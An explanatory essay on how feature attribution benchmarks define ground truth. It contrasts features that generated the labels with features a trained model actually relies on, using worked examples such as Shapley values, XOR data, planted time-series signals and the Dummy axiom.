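# Data-generating ground truth and model-reliance ground truth in feature attribution benchmarks

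## Feature attribution and what a benchmark compares it with

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. Engineers and auditors use attributions to find out what a machine learning model bases its predictions on. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing them, and the methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. To find out which methods to trust, researchers build attribution benchmarks, which use a dataset, a model and a scoring rule to test whether a method gives correct scores. The correct scores are called ground truth, which can be of two kinds, data-generating and model-reliance.

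### Models, features and attributions

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns an output such as a class, a probability or a price. A training procedure adjusts numbers in the function, called weights, until the outputs are close to the known answers, or labels, for a set of examples. The features are the parts of the input, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the time steps of a recording.

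Take a model that predicts the monthly rent of a flat in euros from its floor area in square metres, its distance from the city centre in kilometres and the age of the building in years:

$$f(x) = 300 + 12\,x_{\text{area}} - 30\,x_{\text{distance}} - 2\,x_{\text{age}}$$

The average flat in the data is 60 square metres, 5 kilometres out and 40 years old, so the average prediction is 790 euros. The model predicts 1,120 euros for a flat that is 80 square metres, 2 kilometres out and also 40 years old. An attribution divides the 330-euro difference among the three features. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) shows that for a linear model with statistically independent features, one widely used attribution equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Floor area then receives 12 × 20 = 240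 euros, distance receives −30 × −3 = 90 euros, and age receives −2 × 0 = 0 euros.

The zero is correct for this flat, although the model uses age and would take 60 euros off the rent in a 70-year-old building. A local attribution concerns one prediction, while a global attribution describes the model as a whole, for instance by averaging the size of the local scores over many inputs. Benchmarks have sometimes mixed the two. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of taking a linear model's weights as the correct answer for every input. In the rent example, that practice would count the zero for age as a mistake.

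### The Shapley value

The rent model is easy to divide up because each feature adds its part whatever the others are. Most models do not behave like this. If a model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and both change from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, but neither feature could have raised it alone. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, gives a rule for such cases. Start with no features known, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when each one arrives. Then do the same for every possible order and take each feature's average contribution:

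$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\pi$ is one of the $d!$ orders in which they can be added, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in that order. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. In the multiplication example, the feature added last accounts for the whole increase of 1. Each feature is last in one of the two orders, so each receives ½. With three features there are six orders. Feature 1 comes first in two of them, last in two, second after feature 2 in one, and second after feature 3 in one. Its contributions in these four cases therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

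The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known, as in the 330-euro example. A feature receives exactly zero if adding it never changes $v$, whichever other features are already present.

The user has to choose how to define $v$, because a model needs a value for every feature and the formula does not specify what to substitute for the unknown ones. The multiplication example used zeros. If the starting point is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ instead, feature 2 receives all the credit for the same prediction from the same model. Sarpong and Commey, who use this example, regard both attributions as valid, each relative to its own starting point.

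### Why natural data offer no answer key

Anyone can check an attribution of the rent model, because its formula has three terms. A neural network may have millions of weights, and inspecting them doesn't directly show which pixels mattered. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) writes that quantitative evaluation has remained difficult because the features that are in fact important to a model are unknown.

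Human expectation is a poor substitute for knowing what a model relies on. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a classifier for X-ray images in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to look for the cross. A user who expects to see the tumour highlighted will reject an accurate attribution that highlights the cross. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists real cases of this kind, including a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files and an image classifier that used text printed on the pictures. Neither flaw lowered performance on the test data, so the developers could not have detected it from the accuracy figures.

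Checking whether the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object does not help much either. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) object in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this check depends on the image and its label but not on the model. In a photograph of a cow in a grassy field, for example, the classifier may be using the field.

Another approach is to alter the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. This does involve the model, but Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) warn in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, making the model's output on them unreliable. The measures can also give good scores to uninformative attributions. Average Drop, for example, keeps only the regions that the attribution emphasises and records how much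 confidence the model loses. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map marking every pixel as fully important leaves the image unchanged and so gets the best possible score.

### Planting a signal

When a researcher cannot find out which features matter in a photograph, synthetic data seem to avoid the problem, because the researcher can choose which features carry information about the label.

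The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) makes this a routine procedure for time series. In its introductory example, each series consists of 100 time steps of random noise. Series of one class also contain a smooth bump, and series of the other class contain a burst of oscillation, each 30 steps long and starting at a random position. The bump and burst are the planted signal, a feature deliberately added to the data to predict the label. The package records their position as the ground-truth mask, the set of features that the benchmark counts as the correct answer. The researcher trains a classifier on one batch of series, computes attributions for a fresh batch, and measures how much the time steps with high attribution scores overlap with the mask.

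Image benchmarks follow the same plan with more complex scenes. Arras and colleagues use computer-rendered scenes of three to ten geometric objects on a plain grey surface, paired with questions such as what colour a certain object is. The mask covers the objects that the question concerns. Two questions about one image can therefore have different masks, so the benchmark can detect a method that simply outlines every object. Domeniconi and colleagues place circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They draw the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution, so the background cannot help to predict the class. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts from an existing dataset and modifies it so that a correct attribution is known.

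The reasoning behind these benchmarks is that the planted signal is the only thing in the data that predicts the label, so a trained model that predicts the label well must be using that signal, and a good attribution should point to it.

### A scoring calculation

Suppose that a series has only ten time steps, that the planted signal occupies steps 4 to 6, and that an attribution method returns these scores:

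| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the mask | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Arras and colleagues introduced relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask. Here the total is 12 and the mask, steps 4 to 6, holds 9 of it, so the accuracy is 0.75. An attribution spread evenly over the series would score 0.3. The companion measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the fraction of the k highest-scoring steps that fall inside the mask, where k is the number of steps in the mask, here three. Steps 4, 5 and 7 score highest and two of them are in the mask, so the result is 0.67.

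*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a third option, soft recall, which measures how much of the mask the attribution covers. After rescaling so that the largest score equals 1, steps 4 to 6 have scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and their sum divided by the three steps of the mask is 0.6. The low score at step 6 reduces soft recall, whereas relevance mass accuracy would not fall if the method had put everything on step 4. Arras and colleagues wanted a measure that allows this, because a classifier may well use only part of an object to recognise it.

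This concedes that the mask may differ from the features the model uses, yet the calculation of all these overlap scores uses only the attribution and the mask, not the trained model itself.

### Two ground truths and a chain of three links

The mask in the example records the data-generating ground truth, which is the set of features that are important according to how the data and labels were produced, regardless of any model. The model-reliance ground truth is the set of features that a particular trained model uses, whether or not they produced the labels. An attribution is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relies on, so faithfulness depends only on the model-reliance ground truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws the same distinction.

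The rent model shows how the two ground truths can differ. Suppose a benchmark's author had generated the rents with the rule 220 + 12 × area − 30 × distance, plus some noise, so that age had no effect. In a small training sample, the older flats happened to be cheaper, and the model learned its weight of −2 on age. For a 70-year-old building, an attribution of −60 euros to age would then be correct for the model but not for the rule that generated the data.

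*AGOP-IxG* (2026) has a benchmark that follows this pattern on a larger scale. Its data have twenty features, fifteen of them pure noise. On the linear task, the benchmark calculates the correct attribution for each input by multiplying weights by distances from the mean, much as in the rent example, but the weights come from the labelling rule, the known function that produced the labels. The attributions being tested describe a neural network trained on those labels, with a test accuracy of 92.1%. The calculation of the correct attributions does not include how the network depends on the twenty features.

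Between the rule and the attribution stands a chain with three links:

labelling rule → labelled data → trained model → attribution

The benchmark's designer controls the labelling link, from rule to data. The training link, from data to model, holds if the model relies on the features that the rule used. The attribution link, from model to attribution, holds if the method describes that reliance correctly. Scoring an attribution against the labelling rule compares the two ends of the chain, so it tests the training and attribution links together.

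This makes the 0.75 in the scoring example hard to interpret. If the model relies only on steps 4 to 6, the method has wrongly given a quarter of its attribution to step 7. But if the data generator left a faint trace at step 7 in one of the classes, and the model learned to use it, the attribution may be exactly right. A method that ignored step 7 would then get a higher score despite being less faithful.

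Errors can also cancel. A model might recognise the signal by its leading edge alone while the method highlights the whole signal, so the method gets a perfect score but misrepresents the model. Mucsányi and colleagues describe tests in which Guided Backpropagation, an attribution method for neural networks, kept tracing the outlines of an object even after the experimenters had replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Such a method could score fairly well on a benchmark whose mask is the shape of an object, with very little information about the model.

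Benchmark designers usually take high accuracy as evidence that a trained model relies on the features designed to matter. Domeniconi and colleagues report about 99% test accuracy for all their models. Given this accuracy and their uninformative backgrounds, they consider it reasonable to assume that the features the models use match the ground-truth mask. Baer states this assumption explicitly and adds that it can fail when the generation process introduces unintended differences between the classes. Zhang and colleagues, however, trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring some of the features designed to matter. They conclude that designing the data is not enough to ensure that a model uses the intended features.

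Rawal and colleagues turn the complaint into a principle they call model relativism, under which a good evaluation should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes. A mask fixed for each input violates this principle because it does not depend on the model. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that comparison with an ideal ground truth hides differences in behaviour among models that predict equally well. An auditor needs to see those differences to find out whether a lender's model uses a protected attribute such as ethnicity.

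Planted signals would still be a good ground truth for attributions wherever training reliably made the model use them. When do the two ground truths agree, and what does a benchmark score mean when they differ?

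## Ground truth defined by how the labels were made

Comparing data-generating ground truth with model-reliance ground truth requires an exact definition of each. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe data-generating ground truth as the features "assumed to be intrinsically responsible for the target label". A benchmark's author could interpret this phrase in at least four ways, and the choice can change which features count as ground truth in the same dataset.

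### Four definitions applied to one dataset

A simple example is a dataset with four binary features. The generator draws $a$, $b$ and $c$ independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely. It then computes $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and flips the result at random in 5% of cases to get the label $y$. Last, it produces $d$ by copying $y$, with an error in 10% of cases. In a medical version, $a$ and $b$ could be two gene variants that cause a disease when a patient has exactly one of them, $c$ an unrelated gene, and $d$ a blood marker that rises in patients who have the disease.

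The *rule inputs* are the features that the labelling rule takes as arguments, here $a$ and $b$.

The *associated features* are those that carry information about the label on their own. Only $d$ qualifies, since $d = 1$ raises the probability of $y = 1$ from 50% to 90%. Knowing that $a$ is 1 leaves the probability at 50%, because $b$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds for $b$, and $c$ has no connection with the label.

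The features $a$, $b$ and $d$ are *strongly relevant*, a term from *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) for features that still carry information about the label when all the other features are known. Of every 1,000 cases in which $a$ XOR $b$ is 1, the label is 1 in 950 and 0 in 50. The copy $d$ is 0 in 95 of the 950 and in 45 of the 50. Learning that $d$ is 0 therefore lowers the probability of $y = 1$ from 95% to 95/140, or 67.9%, and learning that $d$ is 1 raises it to 855/860, or 99.4%. The bits $a$ and $b$ also remain informative when $d$ is known, because $d$ is an imperfect copy.

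The *causes* of the label are the features that would change it if they were altered in the world. Switching $a$ or $b$ changes the result of the rule. Switching $d$ does not change the label, because the generator sets $d$ afterward. Similarly, lowering the blood marker would not cure the patient.

| Definition | Condition on a feature $X_j$ | Features in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule inputs | $X_j$ is an argument of the labelling rule | $a$, $b$ |
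| Associated features | $X_j \not\perp Y$ | $d$ |
| Strongly relevant features | $X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ | $a$, $b$, $d$ |
| Causes | setting $X_j$ to another value changes $Y$ | $a$, $b$ |

In the table, $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of", and $X_{-j}$ means all features except $X_j$. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use the same two conditions in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* and show that neither implies the other. The rule inputs and the causes are the same in this example, but they would differ if the generator had computed $a$ from $c$, because changing $c$ would then change the label even though $c$ is not an input to the rule.

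The bit $d$ is strongly relevant only because 5% of the labels are flipped. Without the flips, $a$ and $b$ would determine the label and $d$ would add nothing. John and colleagues built a noise-free dataset of this kind, in which the label is (A0 and A1) or (B0 and B1) and an extra feature agrees with the label 75% of the time. The extra feature is redundant given the other four, but three standard decision-tree algorithms still put it at the root. One of them, C4.5, had an error of 18.8%, which fell to zero when a selection procedure removed unhelpful features before training.

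John and colleagues compared four definitions of relevance from the machine learning literature on another example, which has five features. The label is $X_1$ XOR $X_2$, while $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$ and $X_5$ the opposite of $X_3$. Two of the definitions select only $X_1$, one selects all five features and one selects none, so none of them selects exactly the rule's inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These inputs could not be identified from the data anyway, because a rule using $X_4$ instead of $X_2$ would produce the same labels. John and colleagues call $X_2$ and $X_4$ weakly relevant, meaning that each is informative given some of the other features but not given all of them.

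### The best classifier and the best probability estimate

Even a perfectly trained model need not use all the strongly relevant features. In the first XOR example, the probability of the label depends on both $a$ XOR $b$ and $d$:

| $a$ XOR $b$ | $d$ | Share of cases | Probability that $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 7% | 67.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 7% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 43% | 0.6% |

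A yes-or-no classifier makes the fewest errors if it answers 1 whenever the probability of a 1 is above 50%. In every row that answer equals $a$ XOR $b$, so a classifier that ignores $d$ can reach 95% accuracy, and no classifier can do better. But a model that estimates the probability needs $d$, which lowers the average log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, from 0.199 to 0.119.

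Nilsson, Peña and colleagues prove the general result in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (2007). If every combination of feature values can occur and the probability is almost never exactly 50%, the best probability estimate depends on all the strongly relevant features and no others. The best classifier also depends only on strongly relevant features, but it may ignore some or all of them. Their simplest example has one feature $x$ between 0 and 1, with a probability of $x/2$ for the positive label. This probability rises from 0 to only 50% as $x$ increases, so the best classifier always predicts "negative" without using $x$.

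This matters for benchmarks that define their ground truth through an ideal model. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), the OpenXAI benchmark's synthetic data generator lets users calculate ground-truth attributions given the most accurate possible model. For the XOR data, those attributions would depend on what "accurate" means. A mask containing only $a$ and $b$ fits the simplest ideal classifier, but using it to score explanations of the ideal probability estimate would count a correct attribution to $d$ as a mistake.

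### What planted-signal benchmarks choose

Benchmark designers usually say which features they count as correct, but not which definition of correctness they are using. One exception is the image benchmark XAI-TRIS, which follows the statistical association property. This property requires that a feature receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the label. *AGOP-IxG* counts the inputs to the labeling rule as the correct features.

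Baer's package for time series first assigns a class to a series and then inserts the signal for that class, just as $d$ follows from $y$ in the XOR example, so it has no labelling rule in this sense. Erasing the signal from a finished series would not change its recorded class, so the signal is associated with the label but does not cause it.

The mask doesn't exactly match the associated features either. Because the bump starts at a random position, nearly all 100 time steps fall inside it in some series, and are therefore associated with the class across the dataset. The mask for any one series covers only 30 steps. It marks where the package wrote class-specific content in that series. None of the four definitions captures this, because they all describe features across the whole dataset.

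### Deriving true scores from a known function

Each of the four definitions gives a set of features, whereas an attribution gives amounts. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, obtained true amounts by choosing a function that is easy to divide up. Their inputs are synthetic maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The value at a point is the deviation from normal for the season, and the correlations between points come from real observations. The output is one number representing the climate of some region:

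$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Such a function is called additively separable. Each $C_i$ is a curve made of straight segments, with five break points and $C_i(0) = 0$, so a point at its normal temperature contributes nothing. The true attribution to grid point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$, relative to a map where every point is at its normal temperature.

Suppose there were only two points, with $C_1(2) = 0.4$ and $C_2(-1) = -0.3$. A map with the values 2 and −1 would have an output of 0.1 and attributions of 0.4 and −0.3. Changing the first point from normal to its actual value adds 0.4 whatever the temperature at the second point, so every order in the Shapley calculation gives the same result. This is not true of a product such as $x_1 x_2$.

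These true scores describe $F$, while the attribution methods explain a neural network trained to imitate it. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps, far more than a climate scientist would normally have, so that the network would match $F$ very closely. They consider the comparison fair "only under this condition". They trained the network on 900,000 of the maps, and it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the remaining 100,000.

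The best methods' attributions had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true scores. Mamalakis and colleagues also applied one of these methods, which multiplies each input value by the slope of the model's output at that point, to a linear regression with an $R^2$ of 0.65, and the average correlation fell to about 0.55. The method and the true scores were the same in both tests, so the drop came from the model. Some of the gap between 0.8 and 1 may also come from the network, but the correlation alone isn't enough to determine how much.

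A network that fits its data very well may still not use its inputs as the data-generating equations do. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) found this with the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard small model of chaos. Their network forecast the system's state a short time ahead with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. They compared explanations of the network with reference explanations calculated from the equations alone. The two could differ most in the stable regions, where the forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it depends on its inputs in the wrong way.

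Higgs and colleagues calculated a separate reference for each family of methods, because the families measure different things. With few exceptions, the sizes of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with its own family's reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one.

The choice of formula affects *AGOP-IxG* too. One class in its nonlinear task has the score $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, and the benchmark calculates each feature's true attribution as its value times the slope of the score. At $x_0 = \pi/2$ and $x_1 = 1$, the sine peaks and has zero slope, so $x_1$ receives all the credit. Mamalakis and colleagues' rule would give the two features 1 each, because each term rises from 0 to 1. The *AGOP-IxG* formula also favours methods that multiply inputs by slopes, including the one the paper proposes.

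A later benchmark extends the additive approach to images. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of a picture. Each pixel of a square frame counts +1 and each pixel of a circular frame −1, so a picture with 255 square and 342 circular pixels totals −87 and belongs to the "circles" class. They acknowledge, however, that a pixel's contribution depends on its neighbours, which determine the shape of the frame. The function is therefore not strictly a sum of separate pixel functions. If one adds pixels to a blank image one at a time, the first pixel belongs to neither a circle nor a square, so the argument that every order gives the same answer no longer works.

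### A truth table taken from the rules

Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, requires much less of the model. The benchmark has three synthetic business datasets and uses several columns of each in turn as the target. For every target, Massi fills in a table with 1 for the features connected to it under the generating rules and 0 for the rest. In a dataset of 2,000 in-store purchase records, the entries for promotional spending are:

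| Feature | Correlation with promotional spending | Entry in the truth table |
|---|---|---|
| Household size | 0.98 | 1 |
| Total spend | 0.81 | 1 |
| Time per purchase | 0.77 | 0 |
| Number of purchases | −0.62 | 1 |
| Breakfast spend | 0.05 | 0 |
| Age | −0.04 | 0 |

Time per purchase correlates more strongly with the target than number of purchases does, but only number of purchases counts as correct. A model could easily use time per purchase, and an attribution that correctly reported this would lose points. Massi omits the formulas that generated the data, so a reader cannot work out whether time per purchase is strongly relevant.

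The connections also have no direction. The benchmark gives credit for naming age when the target is breakfast spend, and for naming breakfast spend when the target is age. Spending more on breakfast does not change anyone's age, so the table cannot be a list of causes.

The models being explained are sets of decision trees built with XGBoost, and their $R^2$ ranges from 0.56 to 0.9999 depending on the target. Massi agrees that explanations become unreliable when a model has not captured the relationships in the data, but considers even the weakest of these models informative enough. In Mamalakis and colleagues' test, the linear regression's attributions had a correlation of only 0.55 with the truth, and for two of the twelve targets the XGBoost models fit worse than that regression did.

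### When the model is only a tool

Scoring attributions against the data-generating ground truth makes sense when the purpose is scientific discovery. A climate scientist may train a network on ocean temperatures to learn which regions affect rainfall, not to understand the network itself. The scientist's conclusion about the climate will be wrong if the network has missed a region or if the attribution method has misdescribed the network, so a benchmark that tests training and attribution together measures what matters here. Ewald and colleagues argue that analysts in many fields also want to understand the process behind the data more than the model.

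The right definition then depends on the scientific question. In Ewald and colleagues' example, a doctor has measurements of several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The associated features are the biomarkers that go with the disease, and the strongly relevant features are those that the best possible prediction requires. To find something to treat, the doctor would need to know which biomarkers cause the disease.

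An importance score does not automatically settle any of these questions. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing these scores, distinguishes a model's reliance on a feature from statistical dependence in general. Ewald and colleagues demonstrate the difference with five features. $X_2$ is a nearly exact copy of $X_1$, $X_4$ is a slightly noisier copy of $X_3$, and $X_5$ is independent of the others. The target is $X_4 + X_5 + X_4 X_5$ plus a little noise. They list $X_5$ as the only strongly relevant feature. Strictly, $X_4$ is also strongly relevant, because the noise that separates it from $X_3$ also enters the target. However, losing $X_4$ would raise the squared error only about a hundredth as much as losing $X_5$.

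$X_1$ and $X_2$ have no connection with the target under any of the four definitions. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interaction terms, which explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, and applied permutation importance, a method that shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the error grows. The method assigned importance to both $X_1$ and $X_2$. The fitted model contains the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which stays near zero while the two features are nearly equal but becomes large when shuffling makes them differ. The result is a false discovery for a scientist studying the process behind the data, but it is accurate for someone who wants to know what the model computes, because both features are in the formula.

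## Ground truth defined by what the model uses

A trained model can use a feature in at least four senses, and it can use a feature in one sense but not in another. Whether a feature matters to the model seems easier to determine than whether it matters in the data, because anyone with access to the model can change an input and observe the output, but the answer depends on which sense is meant.

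### Four meanings of reliance

The weakest meaning is *functional dependence*. A model $f$ depends on feature $i$ if changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one input:

$$f(x_i, x_{-i}) \neq f(x_i', x_{-i}) \quad \text{for some } x_i,\ x_i' \text{ and } x_{-i}$$

Here $x_{-i}$ stands for the values of all the other features.

The *replacement effect* and the *share of the output* both describe a feature's effect for one particular input. The replacement effect is the output for that input minus the output when some other value, such as the average, replaces the feature's actual value. A feature's share of the output is the part assigned to it when the whole difference between the prediction and a starting point is divided among the features, as in the Shapley value.

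The fourth meaning is about accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the reliance of a model on a feature as a ratio:

$$MR_i(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with feature } i \text{ scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}$$

Scrambling shuffles the feature's values among the cases, as in permutation importance. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. Fisher and colleagues call this ratio "model reliance". Their term is narrower than "model-reliance ground truth", which a benchmark could base on any of the four meanings.

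The rent model, 300 + 12 × area − 30 × distance − 2 × age, shows how the meanings differ. Suppose again that the rule that generated the rents did not use age, and that the average building is 40 years old.

| Meaning of reliance on age | 40-year-old building | 70-year-old building |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | yes | yes |
| Replacement effect (compared with the average age) | 0 | −60 euros |
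| Share of the difference from the average prediction | 0 | −60 euros |
| Loss ratio when age is scrambled (whole model) | 1 | 1 |

The last row is correct even though age changes the predicted rent of almost every flat, because these changes are all errors. The model is off by −2 euros for every year above the average age, plus the noise in the rents. Scrambled ages are spread out just as widely as the real ones, so the errors are as large as before.

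The ratio can even fall below 1. Suppose flats became 2 euros cheaper with each year of age, but a model predicted that they became 2 euros more expensive. If the model had no other errors, scrambling age would halve its average squared error, giving a ratio of 0.5. A feature the model ignores has a ratio of 1, so this measure would rank it above age, which affects every prediction.

### The Dummy axiom

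A feature that the function does not depend on also fails the other three tests. Replacing it has no effect, it contributes nothing to the difference between two predictions, and scrambling it leaves the loss unchanged. The Dummy axiom in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) requires that a feature receive zero attribution if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses the same condition to define a redundant feature, although "redundant" more often describes features that carry the same information.

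An account of reliance must at least satisfy Dummy, because an account that violates it credits a feature that cannot affect the model's behaviour. Dummy applies to the function a model computes, not to how that function is implemented. A network can have nonzero weights on a feature and still not depend on it, if two paths from the feature cancel exactly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes this independence from implementation explicit by requiring that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions.

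Some widely used methods violate the axiom. The Shapley formula guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the value function $v$, and a feature can change $v$ without changing $f$. This happens in conditional attribution, which fills in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. Knowing a feature that the model doesn't use can then change the values filled in for a feature that it does use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and seven of the weights were exactly zero. Conditional attribution still gave those seven features non-zero scores, whereas Shapley values computed by replacing each unknown feature with a fixed value were zero for all seven.

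Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Dummy is not always a useful requirement. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug may not care which of several correlated genes one fitted model happened to use, and may prefer a method that gives credit to all of them. This is a good reason not to impose the axiom on every use of attribution. But the biologist is asking about the data-generating ground truth, and the model still does not rely on the genes it left unused.

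Dummy is also a weak test, because an attribution of zero for every feature passes it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan therefore add a partial converse, which requires a non-zero score for a feature if an input and its starting point differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. For example, a model with one feature might have an output that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so a method that reports slopes gives the feature a score of zero. As Mucsányi and colleagues point out, the slope is the true rate of change for an infinitesimally small change in the input, which is hardly ever what people want explained.

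The Dummy axiom seldom applies to a neural network's inputs, because ordinary training rarely makes the output exactly independent of any input, even one that is pure noise. The fifteen noise features in the *AGOP-IxG* benchmark have no effect on the labels, but a network trained on those labels probably responds slightly to each of them. If so, the axiom does not require their attributions to be zero, and a small non-zero attribution may be correct.

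### When either feature is enough

Functional dependence separates used features from unused ones, but it cannot say how much each used feature matters. Consider a model that returns the larger of two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, for an input where both equal 1. The features could be two warning signs, either of which is enough to trigger an alarm. With 0 as the replacement value, the possible outputs are:

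$$f(0,0) = 0, \quad f(1,0) = 1, \quad f(0,1) = 1, \quad f(1,1) = 1$$

Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, and removing both changes it to 0. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) uses the same four numbers to compare ways of crediting the parts of an investment strategy for its performance. The table below applies the paper's calculations to this model and to two others that also give 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Each cell lists the score of $x_1$, then the score of $x_2$.

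| Calculation | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 x_2$ | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the starting point | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Remove one feature from the input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Add $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

All three models depend on both features, so functional dependence does not distinguish between them. It also does not rank the features. If $x_2$ drops to 0.9 in the first model, the Shapley values become 0.55 and 0.45 and the effects of removal become 0.1 and 0, but the model still depends on both features.

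Several authors reject the zero scores that features can get when they are removed one at a time. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) argues that removing parts of a model one at a time reveals very little when two parts play the same critical role and only one is necessary, since both get zero despite being important. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes a similar complaint, using a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then levels off. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the output's slope with respect to each input is also zero.

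Moehle and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only calculation with four properties they consider desirable: the scores and the starting value add up to the output, the starting value is correct, features with the same effect get the same score, and a feature's score never falls when its contributions rise. These are sensible rules for dividing a bonus, which is one of the uses the researchers intend, but the rules do not make a score of ½ a measurement of the model. The first model's output in this example is always 0 or 1, so adding or removing a feature never changes it by ½.

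The Shapley values are also equal whether either feature is enough, both are necessary, or each adds half, which hides a difference an auditor might need to know about. To stop the alarm, someone would have to remove both warning signs in the first model but only one in the second. The one-at-a-time calculations distinguish these cases, though their scores don't necessarily add up to the output.

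Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, argue that how to combine a feature's contributions should depend on the scientific question. Averaging them, as the Shapley value does, suits measuring how much a feature contributes. To decide which features can be dropped, they take the smallest contribution instead. In the first model, each feature contributes 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so both minimums are 0. Each zero is correct, because the model can do without either feature if it has the other. The two zeros together don't mean that both features can be dropped, since that would lose the whole output.

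None of these pairs of scores is the one true reliance. The four outputs fully describe what the model does here, and two numbers cannot reproduce them in general. Further axioms still leave a choice of scores. If a model outputs the smaller of two features, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a starting point of zero, the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a straight line from the starting point to the input, gives 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Both methods satisfy Dummy, produce scores that add up to the output, and treat interchangeable features alike. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, admit that preferring one result here is "somewhat subjective".

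### The baseline is part of the question

All the scores for the max model used 0 as the replacement value. The input that supplies replacement values is called the baseline. With a baseline of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the model already outputs 1, so both features receive a score of zero.

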